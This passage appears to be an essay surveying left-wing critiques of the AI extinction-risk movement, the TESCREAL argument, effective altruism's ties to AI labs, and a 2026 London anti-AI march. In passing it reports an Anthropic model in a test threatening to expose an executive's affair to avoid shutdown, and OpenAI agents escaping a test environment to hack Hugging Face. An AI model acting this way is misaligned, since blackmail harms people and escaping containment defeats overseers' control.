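People on the left can reply that ownership affects how much risk a laboratory takes and who can stop it. In the illustrative example, a public laboratory answerable to voters ought to stop at society's 1% limit, while a private one could continue to 50%. They can also read OpenAI's history as that of a nonprofit that needed investors' money and gradually became what the investors wanted. The Ban Act would ban superintelligence for nonprofits as well as companies.

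The reply is reasonable, but it implies that public accountability matters more than public ownership, and the Soviet nuclear industry had only public ownership. Another of Sanders's proposals shows the difficulty. In June 2026 he introduced a bill for a sovereign wealth fund, funded by a one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies. Common Dreams reports that it would give the public "a direct ownership stake". The people who bear the risk would then share the gains, as they should under the externality argument. But the government would also own shares that would lose much of their value if Congress passed the Ban Act.

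Rivalry between states is a harder problem for the left's argument, because it does not depend on profit. The United States and the Soviet Union built tens of thousands of nuclear weapons out of fear and a desire for power. Trump talks about AI in much the same way, and said in the week of the bill's launch that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". If the rival in the illustrative example is a country, its government has the same reason to continue that the firm had.

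Sanders favors a treaty and urged Trump to work with Xi Jinping on a ban. Ro Khanna, a progressive who had opposed SB 1047, called for an agreement with China on inspections and safety standards. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, object to a mandatory American pause without an international deal. The left has reason to be suspicious when a company that would lose money from a pause cites China as the reason to avoid one, but the objection could still be correct. How much an American pause would achieve before a treaty depends on how far behind China is and whether China would slow down too, and breaking up OpenAI would not change either.

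One difficulty remains with themayadecline's point about profits. Even if every strong safety rule cuts profits, many rules that cut profits do nothing for safety. A one-time tax on shares would not make the next model less dangerous. Keeping chatbots out of schools may be good for children, but it doesn't affect experimental systems in laboratories. The effect of a moratorium on data centres is less clear. Training needs computing power, so fewer data centres should slow it down, unless companies build abroad or reserve their existing chips for their most powerful models.

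The AI Populists' answer, as Gage describes it, is that surveillance and job losses are both real harms and "organizing gateways", which bring people into a movement that can later demand structural change. Some favour a "token tax", a charge on the units of text that AI models process, to get the laboratories to negotiate. The tax would also reduce companies' profits, leaving them less to spend on new models and elections.

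This could work, but it depends on the movement still wanting to prevent extinction once it has become powerful. Critics worry about movement capture, in which newcomers' aims replace the original one. A version of this problem already existed in 1949, when Norbert Wiener offered the car workers' union a choice between suppressing the automatic factory and profiting from it. If the union had chosen the profits, it would have had a strong reason to keep the machines running.

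## The left-wing case against the extinction movement

In late April 2026 Bernie Sanders held a panel on the existential threat of AI, and some of his natural allies hated it. Two of his guests, the physicist Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and the AI researcher David Krueger, warned that companies might soon build machines nobody could control. In *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole (with Dr. Nathalie Maréchal)*, an episode of their podcast from the following week, Bender and Hanna (2026) played clips of the event and kept stopping them to object. Emily Bender is a linguist and co-author of the "stochastic parrots" paper. Alex Hanna directs research at the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Timnit Gebru founded.

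Their guest, the technology policy researcher Nathalie Maréchal, admired Sanders's record on labour but thought he had fallen for nonsense. She said the panel put all the agency in an imaginary future machine and excused the people who build AI and profit from it, whereas nobody discusses nuclear weapons as if the bombs made the decisions. Bender objected to the nuclear comparison for a different reason, which was that governments promise to restrain themselves in arms treaties but would be making promises about private companies in an AI treaty. This is not much of an obstacle, since the Chemical Weapons Convention already requires governments to police private chemical firms.

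Four claims recur in the episode and in much left-wing writing on AI: language models understand nothing, so the threat is a fantasy; talk of extinction advertises the product; this talk takes attention from people AI is already harming; and the whole idea comes from an elitist tradition with eugenic roots. People often hold all four, but any one could be true even if the others were false.

### Stochastic parrots

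Gebru lost her job at Google in December 2020 in a dispute over *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, which appeared in 2021. The paper uses "stochastic parrot" to mean a program that strings words together according to how they combine in its training data, without reference to what they mean. It warns about the energy that training uses, about collections of text too large for anyone to check for prejudice, and about readers mistaking fluent output for a person's considered opinion, but not about extinction.

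Bender and the computational linguist Alexander Koller had made the philosophical argument a year earlier. They imagined a clever octopus that taps an underwater cable between two stranded islanders. It learns which messages usually follow which, and starts to answer in place of one islander. This works until the other islander, facing an angry bear, asks how to make a weapon out of sticks. The octopus has never encountered sticks or bears, so it can't give a useful answer. Bender and Koller concluded that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning, even in principle.

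Even if they were right about meaning, it wouldn't follow that AI is harmless, because the danger depends on what a system can do. A chess program can beat any human without understanding what a king is. Bender gave a similar example while mocking Tegmark's point that the smartest species at the zoo is not the one in the cages. She said that plenty of viruses and bacteria can take us out, meaning that intelligence does not decide who dominates whom. But if something without a mind can kill millions of people, proving that a language model has no mind would not show that it is safe.

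The octopus was also supposed to fail when it met something new, an expectation that has held up poorly for language models. In November 2026, Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, reports that Anthropic then used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. On the podcast, Hanna and Bender had dismissed rising test scores because the tests measure little that matters in the real world and because models may have seen the answers in training. Both objections are fair for many benchmarks, but neither applies to a proof that nobody had written before.

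Mathematics is an unusually favourable case, because the checker shows at once where an argument has gone wrong. A sceptic can also accept the proof and still hold that the AI is only a brilliant tool. The technology journalist Brian Merchant takes roughly this position in *The politics and possibilities of ‘AI could kill us all’* (2026), arguing that AI systems do harm because people have programmed and directed them to. One of his examples, the hacking of other companies, fits this argument badly, because OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environment when they attacked Hugging Face. Merchant could answer that OpenAI is to blame for running them carelessly. It may well be, but even if it is wholly to blame, that doesn't show that it controlled them.

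Bender also dismissed as interactive fiction a test Tegmark had described, in which an Anthropic model facing shutdown threatened to reveal an executive's affair. In a sense it was fiction, because the researchers had made up the executive. But a model with access to a real mailbox could produce the same words in an email that would actually be sent.

### Is the left "missing out"?

The writer Dan Kagan-Kans thinks the idea that chatbots are parrots has become an article of faith. His February 2026 essay in Transformer, *The left is missing out on AI*, quotes The Nation, The New Republic, The New York Review of Books and n+1 describing chatbots as machines that merely calculate, predict or rearrange. He also cites the novelist Cory Doctorow, who calls AI "spicy autocomplete", and a similar social media post with more than 70,000 likes. In autumn 2025, an n+1 article predicted that progress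 would stall. Within weeks, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had released models that Kagan-Kans considers good enough to change daily life.

Kagan-Kans's explanation is mostly about universities. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who runs an AI programme at Cambridge, told him that researchers who expected fast progress tended to leave for companies, which had the computing power. Those who stayed were therefore more sceptical on average, and people on the left listen to professors more than to corporate scientists. Kagan-Kans concedes that the left had reasons for doubt. Matt Bruenig, a left-wing policy writer who does not share the autocomplete view, reminded him that the technology industry had spent the previous decade promoting cryptocurrency.

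Kagan-Kans compares the left's dismissal of AI to climate denial. Carbon dioxide absorbs enough infrared radiation to warm the planet, even though its share of the atmosphere, 0.04%, sounds too small to matter. Dismissing AI because "it just predicts the next word" similarly treats a description of the mechanism as a measurement of its effect. Rutger Bregman, a Dutch historian known for advocating a universal basic income, has also likened the left's dismissal to climate denial.

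The comparison fits the style of argument but not the evidence. Climate scientists agree that people are warming the planet, while AI researchers disagree about extinction. Maréchal made the opposite mistake when she claimed an "overwhelming scientific consensus" that the fear is "cuckoo". In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, more than half put the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control at 10% or more.

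Kagan-Kans's evidence also doesn't fully support his thesis. His quotations from four magazines show that the view is respectable on the left, but not how common it is. He cites a finding that 44% of Republican political consultants use AI at work every day, against 28% of Democratic ones, but this doesn't measure their views on risk. He also admits that left-of-centre politicians are doing better than the intellectuals, with Sanders as his main example. However, the complaint also comes from within the left. Garrison Lovely had already made it to fellow socialists, as he explained in *My cover story in Jacobin*, warning that they were giving up a chance to shape the technology.

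Merchant (2026), in *Actually, the left is winning the AI debate*, replied that Kagan-Kans had the politics backwards. Merchant wrote that Americans were more worried than enthusiastic about AI, that coalitions were stopping data centres, and that the public had cheered the actors and screenwriters who struck over AI in 2023. Much of this opposition drew on left-wing arguments about labour, energy and the unpaid use of artists' work. Merchant suspected that people who accuse the left of ignorance want to change the terms of a debate they are losing.

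Merchant was writing mostly about public opinion, and Kagan-Kans mostly about whether left-wing intellectuals had understood what the technology could do. A movement can win public support and still be unprepared for what comes next. Merchant also does not fit the caricature of someone who thinks AI is fake. In a discussion published by the Carnegie Endowment, he said there was little controversy over its ability to write code.

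Catherine Bracy takes a position between them in *The Critics are Right*. She leads TechEquity, which coordinates more than 40 left-leaning groups on AI policy in California. She thinks the left is in better shape than its critics believe, but credits much of that to the "almost comically villainous" way AI billionaires talk. In her view, whether AI will soon match people at most work does not matter politically, because AI is already changing society. She worries that the left answers with phrases like "algorithmic bias" and "surveillance capitalism" while the right talks about children, marriage and the dignity of work.

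Bracy reached this view partly at a Future of Life Institute conference in New Orleans. She had never met 97% of the people there, who included religious leaders and parents who blamed chatbots for their children's deaths, and she found that they agreed on how to govern AI. Her advice about language seems sound, but the question she sets aside affects which policies the left will pursue. A left that expects chatbots to stay about as capable as they are now will write laws on hiring and privacy, while one that expects superintelligence will also want the power to halt a training run.

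### Extinction talk as marketing

Merchant has accused AI companies of using fear to sell their products since at least 2023, when he wrote a Los Angeles Times column headed "Afraid of AI? The startups selling it want you to be" and discussed it with the podcaster Justin Hendrix. He now calls the practice "doom marketing". Warning that a product is dangerously powerful also advertises its power, which may appeal to investors, customers and governments. Executives have made this suspicion easy to hold by building a technology they say might destroy the world. As Ó hÉigeartaigh observed, this makes them look like either psychopaths or liars. But they may instead be frightened and expect a rival to build it anyway.

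Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, separates three versions of the charge: that the companies want to hype the product, distract from nearer harms, or achieve regulatory capture, meaning rules that only a few well-connected firms can satisfy. His main reply is that people with nothing to sell are just as worried. Most of the researchers in the 2024 survey were academics with no company affiliation. Daniel Kokotajlo put about $2 million of OpenAI shares at risk by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticise the company when he left. Dario Amodei was debating the danger with Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and when he did not work in technology.

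This is enough to show that the companies did not invent the fear. It counts less against Merchant's version, because Merchant agrees that people in the industry have obsessed over extinction for years, and a sincere belief can still be good for business. But Merchant's version cannot establish whether the danger is real, just as oil companies' eagerness to sell carbon capture has no bearing on whether the planet is warming.

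If extinction talk helped the industry as a whole, we would also expect the industry to encourage it. But in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic drew enormous attention, much of the industry opposed it. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) collected more than 10,000 posts attacking AI safety and traced many of them to accounts linked to the White House, Andreessen Horowitz and Leading the Future. Johnston chose the accounts because they were pushing this line, so the figures don't measure the industry's share of all criticism. He also found critics with no known industry ties, including a few on the left who call the fears hype.

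The charge of regulatory capture deserves more respect than the other versions because it can be checked against individual bills. It can hold even when a company sincerely believes its own warnings, since the company may still write a law that suits itself. California's SB 1047 is poor evidence for the charge because the biggest companies fought the bill. A draft federal bill that leaked from Anthropic in 2026 is better evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), who shares the fear of superintelligence, judged the draft "not clearly superior to passing nothing" in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* because it would have overridden so much state law.

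### Attention for present harms

The Berlin group AlgorithmWatch makes a moderate form of the distraction argument. Its *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) accepts that long-term risks are serious but objects to the "outsized attention" that superintelligence receives while existing models already need governing. AI Now Institute's *Artificial Power* explains why governing existing systems is urgent. Banks, employers and courts have used automated decision systems for more than a decade, and the institute finds that these systems strengthen whoever deploys them and leave the people subject to their decisions less secure.

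Hanna goes further, saying that x-risk policy takes "all the other oxygen out of the room" and that SB 1047 prevented laws on discrimination, labour and data transparency. California's record only partly supports this. A bill against discrimination by automated systems failed in the same session, though business groups had lobbied against it. But Governor Newsom signed more than a dozen other AI bills that season, including one that makes developers publish information about their training data. Bender's own example from Washington also offers only partial support. Of the nine AI forums Senator Chuck Schumer held in 2023, Bender counted one that was entirely about x-risk.

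The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the distraction claim directly in 2025, in three survey experiments with 10,800 participants. Participants read headlines about AI catastrophe, present harms or benefits. The catastrophe headlines made them more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which already concerned them more. This is good evidence about readers, but it doesn't show whether legislators and foundations divert limited time and money from present harms.

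Merchant tells people who ask him that AI will not kill them all, but he thinks the fear may help fuel the movement against big tech. He thinks Coxon's warning spread so far in 2026 partly because the public already disliked how the companies behaved. Maréchal rejects this sort of reasoning. Progressive groups in Washington keep telling her that they should ally with x-risk campaigners and steer them towards civil rights, since the same policies would help with both. She answers that no policy can reduce a made-up risk. That would be decisive if she were right about the risk, so her case against the alliance depends entirely on the claim that language models are parrots.

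### TESCREAL

Gebru and Émile Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Singularitarians expect runaway machine intelligence, cosmists want minds to spread through space, and longtermists hold that shaping the far future is among today's most important moral tasks. In a 2024 paper, Gebru and Torres argued that these movements form a single bundle, rooted in twentieth-century eugenics, that drives the race to build AGI. They recommended building systems for defined tasks instead, because engineers can test such systems.

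Part of their case is about where the movement's ideas came from. They start with Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" and was also president of the British Eugenics Society. They then trace the ideas through the Extropians' mailing lists to Nick Bostrom and Yudkowsky, and from them to effective altruism. Bostrom listed "dysgenic" pressures among possible existential risks in 2002, and in 2023 he apologised for a racist email he had sent to the Extropians' list in the 1990s. They also object to the movement's values. Longtermists count people who might one day exist, and Bender jokes about a figure of 10 to the 58th power. Compared with that many people, the claims of a few billion poor people alive today can seem negligible.

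Journalists keep finding more links between the people involved. *The Overton Window Shifts Toward TESCREAL* (Torres, 2026) draws on a New York Times profile in which Amodei, at Princeton in 2007, enthusiastically tells a friend about Ray Kurzweil's book on the Singularity. Torres once worked as a research assistant to Kurzweil and is now setting up an institute to take the argument to newly elected progressives.

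This history is a weak argument against x-risk, though. The British socialist Sidney Webb supported eugenics and John Maynard Keynes helped to run the Eugenics Society, but hardly anyone on the left would abolish the welfare state for that reason. The TESCREAL bundle also groups people who want to build superintelligence as fast as possible with people who want to send its builders to prison. Gebru and Torres can reply that both groups started with the same hope for a post-human future and disagree only about when it will be safe. That is true of Yudkowsky, but it can't be true of every nurse or union member who has since come to share his fear.

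Torres thinks AGI should not be built and has supported Stop AI. Someone who accepts the whole TESCREAL argument can therefore want much the same ban as Sanders while mistrusting nearly everyone who has worked on it.

### Effective altruism and the AI companies

That mistrust has spread to people who themselves fear superintelligence. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, which backed SB 1047. Hendrycks (2026) warns in *Suicidal Compassion* that utilitarians at AI companies imagine a universe full of blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to create it. Two months later, Williams (2026) argued in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that effective altruists had grown too close to the companies and too willing to hand the future to machines, and called on "humanists" to take over the lead.

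AI safety donors and AI companies have several ties. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Jaan Tallinn, a Skype founder and long-standing AI safety donor, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) describes his move from the field's largest funder to a job designing Claude's character. In October 2026 Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. In *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, Torres (2026) calls the company "basically an EA organization" and expects the sale to send billions of dollars into the movement. Groups that depend on that money would have to decide whether to campaign for a ban that could make their donors' shares worthless.

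Some effective altruists criticized their community's closeness to AI companies early on. In March 2023 the psychologist Geoffrey Miller, commenting on Akash (2023), in *[Linkpost] Scott Alexander reacts to OpenAI's latest post*, urged fellow effective altruists to set aside their "all-too-close ties to the AI industry" and treat the companies as the real existential risk. Another reader compared the companies to Exxon. A later LessWrong essay, *What just happened?*, argues that the community had long been unwilling to challenge powerful institutions, and that its near silence about AI companies until recently was the clearest sign of this.

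In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) sets out the best replies before rejecting them. Commercial success gives Anthropic influence over policy that no protest group has. Its example has probably improved its competitors' safety practices, and its models misbehave less than OpenAI's. Mowshowitz, who is often exasperated by the company, likewise thinks it can be the best available option and still not be good enough. Coxon and Kokotajlo also show that some insiders will give up a fortune to speak out, although they had to leave to do it.

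The Trump administration, meanwhile, attacks the movement for the opposite fault. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reports that officials accuse effective altruists of promoting AI "doom". The two accusations are compatible, because effective altruists could be frightening the public about AI while financing its development. Anthropic's strategy, as CA23 describes it, more or less requires both. The company would race to build the most capable AI it can control, then pause and use its lead over its rivals, which CA23 predicts will be less than a month, for safety research.

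## The complaint that AI risk protests have become generic activism

On 28 February 2026, about 300 people marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google. The march brought together critics of big tech and campaigners concerned about human extinction from AI. PauseAI UK organised it with a new group called Pull the Plug and several smaller groups. Both main organisers were pleased with the march, but one marcher later wrote that it had felt like generic left-wing activism.

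### One march with two invitations

Pull the Plug was only a few months old. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* reports that Harry Atkinson, a former film story editor, and Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of the climate group Extinction Rebellion, set it up at the end of 2025. They want legally binding citizens' assemblies, in which a representative sample of the public hears from experts and then decides how the country should use AI. Among the smaller partners, Assemble campaigns for citizens' assemblies on many subjects, and Mad Youth Organise wants a tax on technology companies to fund mental health programmes.

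The two main groups advertised the march differently. In its invitation, PauseAI warned that leading scientists thought AI might cause human extinction, and demanded that the head of every AI company support a "pause in principle", which means agreeing to stop if every other company and country did too, with independent auditors checking. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had already said he would, so PauseAI directed the demand mostly at Sam Altman and Dario Amodei.

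In *March Against The Machines*, its invitation to the same event, Pull The Plug blames a few technology companies for stripping people's lives of creativity, security and connection, and asks the British government to pay for citizens' assemblies. The invitation does not mention extinction or chief executives' promises. In the press release after the march, PauseAI (2026) led with its own demand and described its partners as working on "existing societal harms".

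The speakers were just as varied. Irina Tavera, PauseAI's organising director, talked about autonomous weapons and compared the present to the dawn of nuclear weapons. Rachael Kent, a lecturer at King's College London who had won a class action against Apple over its App Store prices, talked about corporate power. According to Real Media's *Pull the Plug*, the philosopher Tom Stoneham warned that developers wanted to connect 140 new data centres to the grid. These would need 50 gigawatts, more than the 45 the whole country had used at its February peak. Outside DeepMind, Maxime Fournes, who worked in the AI industry for twelve years and now runs PauseAI Global, said that people with very different worries had all concluded that the answer was to slow down.

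Marchers chanted "Pause AI, 'cause we don't wanna die", but also "Stop the slop", "Whose tech? Our tech!" and "Techbros, back in the basement!"

Transformer put the crowd at 300 at its peak. Pull the Plug counted 500 over the whole day, and Real Media reported a couple of hundred. Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026), a volunteer's recollection, describes "thousands", which no other count supports. Even 300 was far more than the few dozen who attended PauseAI's protest the previous summer.

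The day ended in a church hall in Bloomsbury with hot food and an assembly. People sat at about a dozen tables and discussed what worried them about AI and what to do about it. Each table then reported to the room. One had agreed only that people should be able to hide the AI button in WhatsApp. Somebody then summarised the reports, listing extinction first, followed by many other concerns.

### What the marcher meant by "generic"

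The marcher, whose account appeared on LessWrong, had never been to a protest before and expected superintelligence to kill everyone if the companies built it, quite possibly within five years. The marcher was otherwise fairly enthusiastic about AI, took deepfakes and job losses seriously, and thought worries about water use were silly. PauseAI's founders started with a similar outlook.

The author enjoyed walking with people who did not want humanity to kill itself, and liked Fournes's speech. But most of the other speeches seemed dumb, and the event as a whole felt like "a sort of generic lefty anti-big-tech thing", which the author did not want to lend weight to. The author explained in a footnote that the objection was mostly to "generic", and much less to "lefty" or "anti-big-tech".

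The footnote matters because people have since repeated the phrase as a complaint about the left. A vegetarian who commented on the post gave a good parallel. Suppose people campaign to close mink farms because the animals might spread a dangerous flu, and their protest turns into a general demonstration against factory farming. A vegetarian could agree with everything the protesters said and still think the protest had lost its original purpose.

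Critics who call a protest "generic" could mean that speakers said false or irrelevant things, that other messages diluted the one about extinction, or that the tone put off likely supporters. They could also mean that marchers lent support to causes they reject by turning up, or that newcomers might eventually take over the movement. These complaints need different evidence, and a single afternoon's march in King's Cross can provide only some of it.

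### False and irrelevant speeches

The author heard a speaker at the march make a basic factual error, saying that Anthropic had given in to the Pentagon in a dispute that week over military use of the company's models. Anthropic had not given in, and Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, had just declared it a supply chain risk. OpenAI replaced it as the supplier of AI for the military's classified systems.

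It is harder to judge whether Kent's speech was relevant. Transformer noted that it "hardly touched on AI". The LessWrong author complained about a speech, apparently the same one, that attacked monopolies and companies' duties to their shareholders, and pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic had neither a monopoly nor publicly traded shares. The point about shares is weaker now, since Anthropic filed to sell them to the public in October. Kent's subject had little to do with a pause in principle, but it was closely related to Pull the Plug's demand, because the group's main objection is that a few companies control AI. People who had answered different invitations could reasonably disagree about whether she was off topic.

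Stoneham's numbers are striking, but they describe requests for grid connections, and developers won't necessarily build everything they ask to connect. The author objected instead to the assumption that powering data centres with nuclear reactors would be bad. The crowd did make that assumption. Lloyd Evans (2026), in *My lesson in misery from an anti-AI march*, a scornful report for The Spectator, heard whistles and boos at the words "nuclear power". But this is a disagreement about energy policy, and the speaker had not made a factual mistake.

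The extinction campaigners also simplified expert opinion. PauseAI's release quotes Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, as saying that most experts put the chance of extinction from superintelligence at 10 to 50 per cent. Many AI researchers do put the risk at 10 per cent or more, but the quotation omits the many others who put it lower.

The march supports a modest version of this complaint, because it included one false statement and at least two speeches that had little to do with extinction. The harsher judgement, that most of the speeches were dumb, depends partly on already disagreeing with the speakers about nuclear power and corporations.

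### Whether the extinction message got lost

The best evidence of dilution comes from an Extinction Rebellion volunteer who was happy with the march. She describes a man in his thirties who joined the procession as it passed and asked about her biggest fears. She thought first of warfare, surveillance and powerful systems that society could not govern, but these seemed hard to explain to a stranger, so she told him about the electricity and water that data centres use. They went on to talk about nature, creativity and jobs. By her account, the conversation was thoughtful, but he did not hear that anyone at the march expected AI to kill them.

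Nobody had told her to leave extinction out. She chose what was easiest to explain, and data centres will usually win on that basis.

The assembly diluted the message in another way. At the LessWrong author's table, three people worried mostly about extinction and three mostly about other things. The table's summary listed each worry once, however many people shared it, so extinction became one item among many even though it was the main worry of half the table. The author had not volunteered to write the summary, and admitted that giving extinction half the space would have felt rude. People who fear extinction may help dilute their own message out of politeness.

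PauseAI can bring more people to a bigger event even if they make up a smaller share of the crowd. In *One year of PauseAI UK*, a review of its progress, PauseAI UK says that its supporters and Pull the Plug's were present in equal numbers. A reader of the LessWrong post guessed from the sign-ups that Pull the Plug's supporters outnumbered PauseAI's by three to one. With 300 marchers, PauseAI would have had 150 people by the first estimate and 75 by the second. Both figures exceed the turnout at its largest protest before that year, which was under 50. A few hundred people also heard its speakers. A full-time PauseAI volunteer made roughly this argument in reply to the post, saying that the numbers had gone up with little dilution.

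The comparison doesn't prove that the partnership caused the increase. PauseAI's protests were already growing, and it might have brought 100 people by itself.

One marcher had the opposite complaint. In *Pull the Plug/Pause AI Protest in London Thoughts*, sayyesdono objected to "doomer" rhetoric and to speakers who hyped AI as a transformative technology, and thought this was the worst possible basis for a popular front. The two accounts probably differ because each person noticed the speeches they disliked. They do at least suggest that the extinction message was prominent enough for someone who rejected it to object.

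The LessWrong author had said that news coverage would help decide whether going had been worthwhile, and the coverage was mixed. PauseAI UK lists MIT Technology Review, The Independent and The Wall Street Journal among the outlets that covered the march, and the author thought the MIT Technology Review article was mixed. Transformer wrote mostly about the marchers' varied motives. Evans, who thought the whole thing absurd, reported that marchers enthusiastically joined in a chant of "If they build Big AI, every one of us will die". The LessWrong author had not heard that chant. A commenter who had started an extinction chant near the front thought it was the only thing that had made the trip worthwhile.

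### Whether other fears lead people to extinction

PauseAI's supporters also argue that the other messages help lead people to concern about extinction. The volunteer who defended the march called disempowerment a coherent "on-ramp" to extinction risk. Someone who already feels that companies are putting machines in charge of schools and workplaces without asking can more easily accept that people might lose control altogether. PauseAI UK similarly describes job losses and killer robots as important in their own right and as "a good stepping stone" to the fear of extinction. It presents all these dangers as points on one scale that the world moves along as AI becomes more powerful.

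This is a reasonable guess about how people change their minds, and the march offers a little evidence for and against it. Callum Burns-Curd, who has a master's degree in computational intelligence, told Transformer he doubted that current models had catastrophic abilities. He came anyway because the pace of progress alarmed him, and he named extinction by a badly designed machine as his main concern. But Extinction Rebellion's volunteer, who had plainly come to worry about disempowerment, wrote an article about the march without mentioning human extinction.

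Pull the Plug's position had changed little by the end of the year. *Let People Control AI*, its call for another march on 5 December, lists misinformation, surveillance, copyright theft, pressure on public services and damage to the environment, but not extinction. It adds that AI is already hurting women, racialised people and trans people in particular. An organisation's publicity can lag behind its members' views, though, and some people on that march carried placards reading "Stop AI before it stops us".

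People can also join the movement without an on-ramp. *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026) reports that tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI UK within days in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic and the news of AI agents hacking companies. They were responding to direct warnings about extinction. Joseph Miller, the group's director, told Foot that "suddenly the message clicks". They did not need to hear a speech about app stores first, though some may already have spent years worrying about jobs or surveillance.

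### Basements, tech bros and the look of activism

The LessWrong author responded with an obscenity to the chant about sending chief executives and tech bros back to the basement, and thought organisers should know that people like the author would react that way. The author still liked PauseAI and might go to another of its protests, but probably not one it organised with a group the author disliked.

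One reader thought this result was inevitable, because protest is a left-wing medium and the people who are good at it do not think like LessWrong users. This reader said that by far the most talented speaker at a PauseAI protest outside OpenAI in March 2024 was a woman who accused AI companies of violence against Palestinians. Her speech may not have made sense, the reader said, but nobody else there could match her passion.

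Other readers pointed to right-wing protests. The March for Life, an annual anti-abortion demonstration in Washington, is mostly right-wing and has drawn six-figure crowds for more than twenty years. One reader suggested that protest was a populist medium. Another suggested that the left and right protest differently, with left-wing organisations planning the slogans and handing out the placards, whereas early Tea Party supporters just turned up. That fits the King's Cross march, where the organisers gave people placards as they arrived.

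The March for Life is good evidence that mass protest need not be left-wing. But in London in early 2026, the people who knew how to run a march mostly came from groups like Extinction Rebellion. A movement that wants right-wing or apolitical protesters has to train its own organisers, as PauseAI has begun to do at its conferences.

PauseAI UK took the complaint about tone seriously, and it agrees with its critic that tone can drive people away. Its members argued at length in their group chat over whether "techbro" was a useful word or a slur, and one participant thought the side against using it had won. PauseAI UK says it aims for a more measured tone than most campaigners, and that many of its members had never campaigned before. It regards this as a strength, because it hopes to appeal to a "silent majority" who are not very political.

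Some critics think even polite protests would do harm. In December 2024, a LessWrong post argued that the public increasingly sees activists as people who attack works of art, block roads, suppress inconvenient research and lie about their opponents. The author shared PauseAI's goal and acknowledged that it does none of these things, but thought it had adopted the look and language of groups that do, so people would associate AI safety with those groups and trust it less. The author wanted PauseAI to change almost everything it did and donors to fund almost anything else.

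The post offers no evidence about what the public thinks, which weakens its argument. One reader replied that the claim would be huge if true, but that the analysis was too shallow to change anyone's mind. The London march gives the post some small support. Evans reports that the marchers held up three lanes of traffic and trapped an ambulance for a few minutes. PauseAI had arranged the event with the police as a legal, family-friendly march, but a driver stuck behind it would not have known that.

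On the Effective Altruism Forum, another critic recalled PauseAI protesters calling Altman and Amodei evil. When someone asked for proof, the critic found a video in which the protesters instead chanted that various companies "suck" and that Amodei and Hassabis were "reckless". The critic still thought this looked juvenile to onlookers. A defender answered that "reckless" was mild for a protest, and that it was easy to imagine people chanting it in a successful campaign for a pause. Another participant compared PauseAI to a beginner who wanders onto the pitch during a professional football match and gets in the way of players scoring goals. Someone replied that the professionals had no strikers and that many of them were colluding with the other team.

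Much of this dispute is about who the audience is. The volunteer who defended the London march said it was aimed at the general public, journalists and the politicians who listen to them, and not mainly at LessWrong. That is a fair answer to someone who only dislikes rhyming slogans. But PauseAI says it also wants to recruit people who already believe in the danger and are coming to their first protest.

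The march's tone put off at least one likely supporter, but the march cannot show how many others stayed at home or left early, or how many joined because the event was lively. The September surge in membership doesn't settle this either, since most of the new members had probably never heard the chants.

### Lending weight to other causes

The author's worry about adding one more body to a cause is the easiest to document. Within about a week, Extinction Rebellion wrote that the march's message was closely aligned with its own three demands, which are to tell the truth, act now and decide together. It then linked the march to climate, racial and migrant justice, and invited readers to another demonstration a month later. Extinction Rebellion insists that it is non-partisan and that this has nothing to do with "regular left versus right-wing politics". Someone who fears superintelligence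 but also wants strict limits on immigration might disagree.

Critics of the left call this kind of activism the omnicause, meaning that supporters of one left-wing cause are expected to support all the others. The term is pejorative, but Extinction Rebellion openly defends the idea. Its volunteer argued that the same concentration of wealth and power lies behind AI, fossil fuels, war and inequality, so people who fight one of them are already fighting the rest. The LessWrong author misunderstood what the march was about if that diagnosis is right, but otherwise 300 people helped to promote a mistaken one.

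The plans for the December march made the other causes more explicit. Pull The Plug's registration form, *Sign Up to March Against the Machines*, let people choose a climate, anti-racist, LGBTQ+, trade union or student bloc, or "Other". It had no bloc for people mainly concerned about extinction.

The campaign for a pause also drew on protesters with other concerns. Transformer reported on a group of picture-book authors and illustrators who had come because companies had used artists' work without permission. One had spent six hours sewing a flag that called AI "the thief of everything". In its release, PauseAI counted them among more than 300 people who had marched for a pause in advanced AI development. An illustrator who wants to be paid but has no opinion about superintelligence could make the same complaint as the LessWrong author.

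This grievance is therefore well supported, but walking to Google helped other causes only slightly and gave them no money or votes. Whether even that much help is acceptable depends on how bad one thinks the other cause is, and the author had trouble deciding where to draw the line. It would be absurd to refuse every ally with whom one seriously disagrees, or to back anyone who opposes the same companies.

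### Leicht's argument that a movement will drift

Capture is the most serious of the charges, and a single march can't establish it, because capture would take months or years. The fullest argument that it will happen came before the march, in Anton Leicht's *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement*, published two weeks before *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out in September 2025. Leicht, an AI policy writer, urged funders and respectable organisations to keep well away from popular campaigns.

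Leicht observes that most people who want AI regulated have not been persuaded by arguments about loss of control. A movement large enough to matter would have to draw on fears about jobs, the environment, inequality and big tech. It would then need something to keep these people committed to the original purpose, and Leicht thinks AI safety has nothing that could do this.

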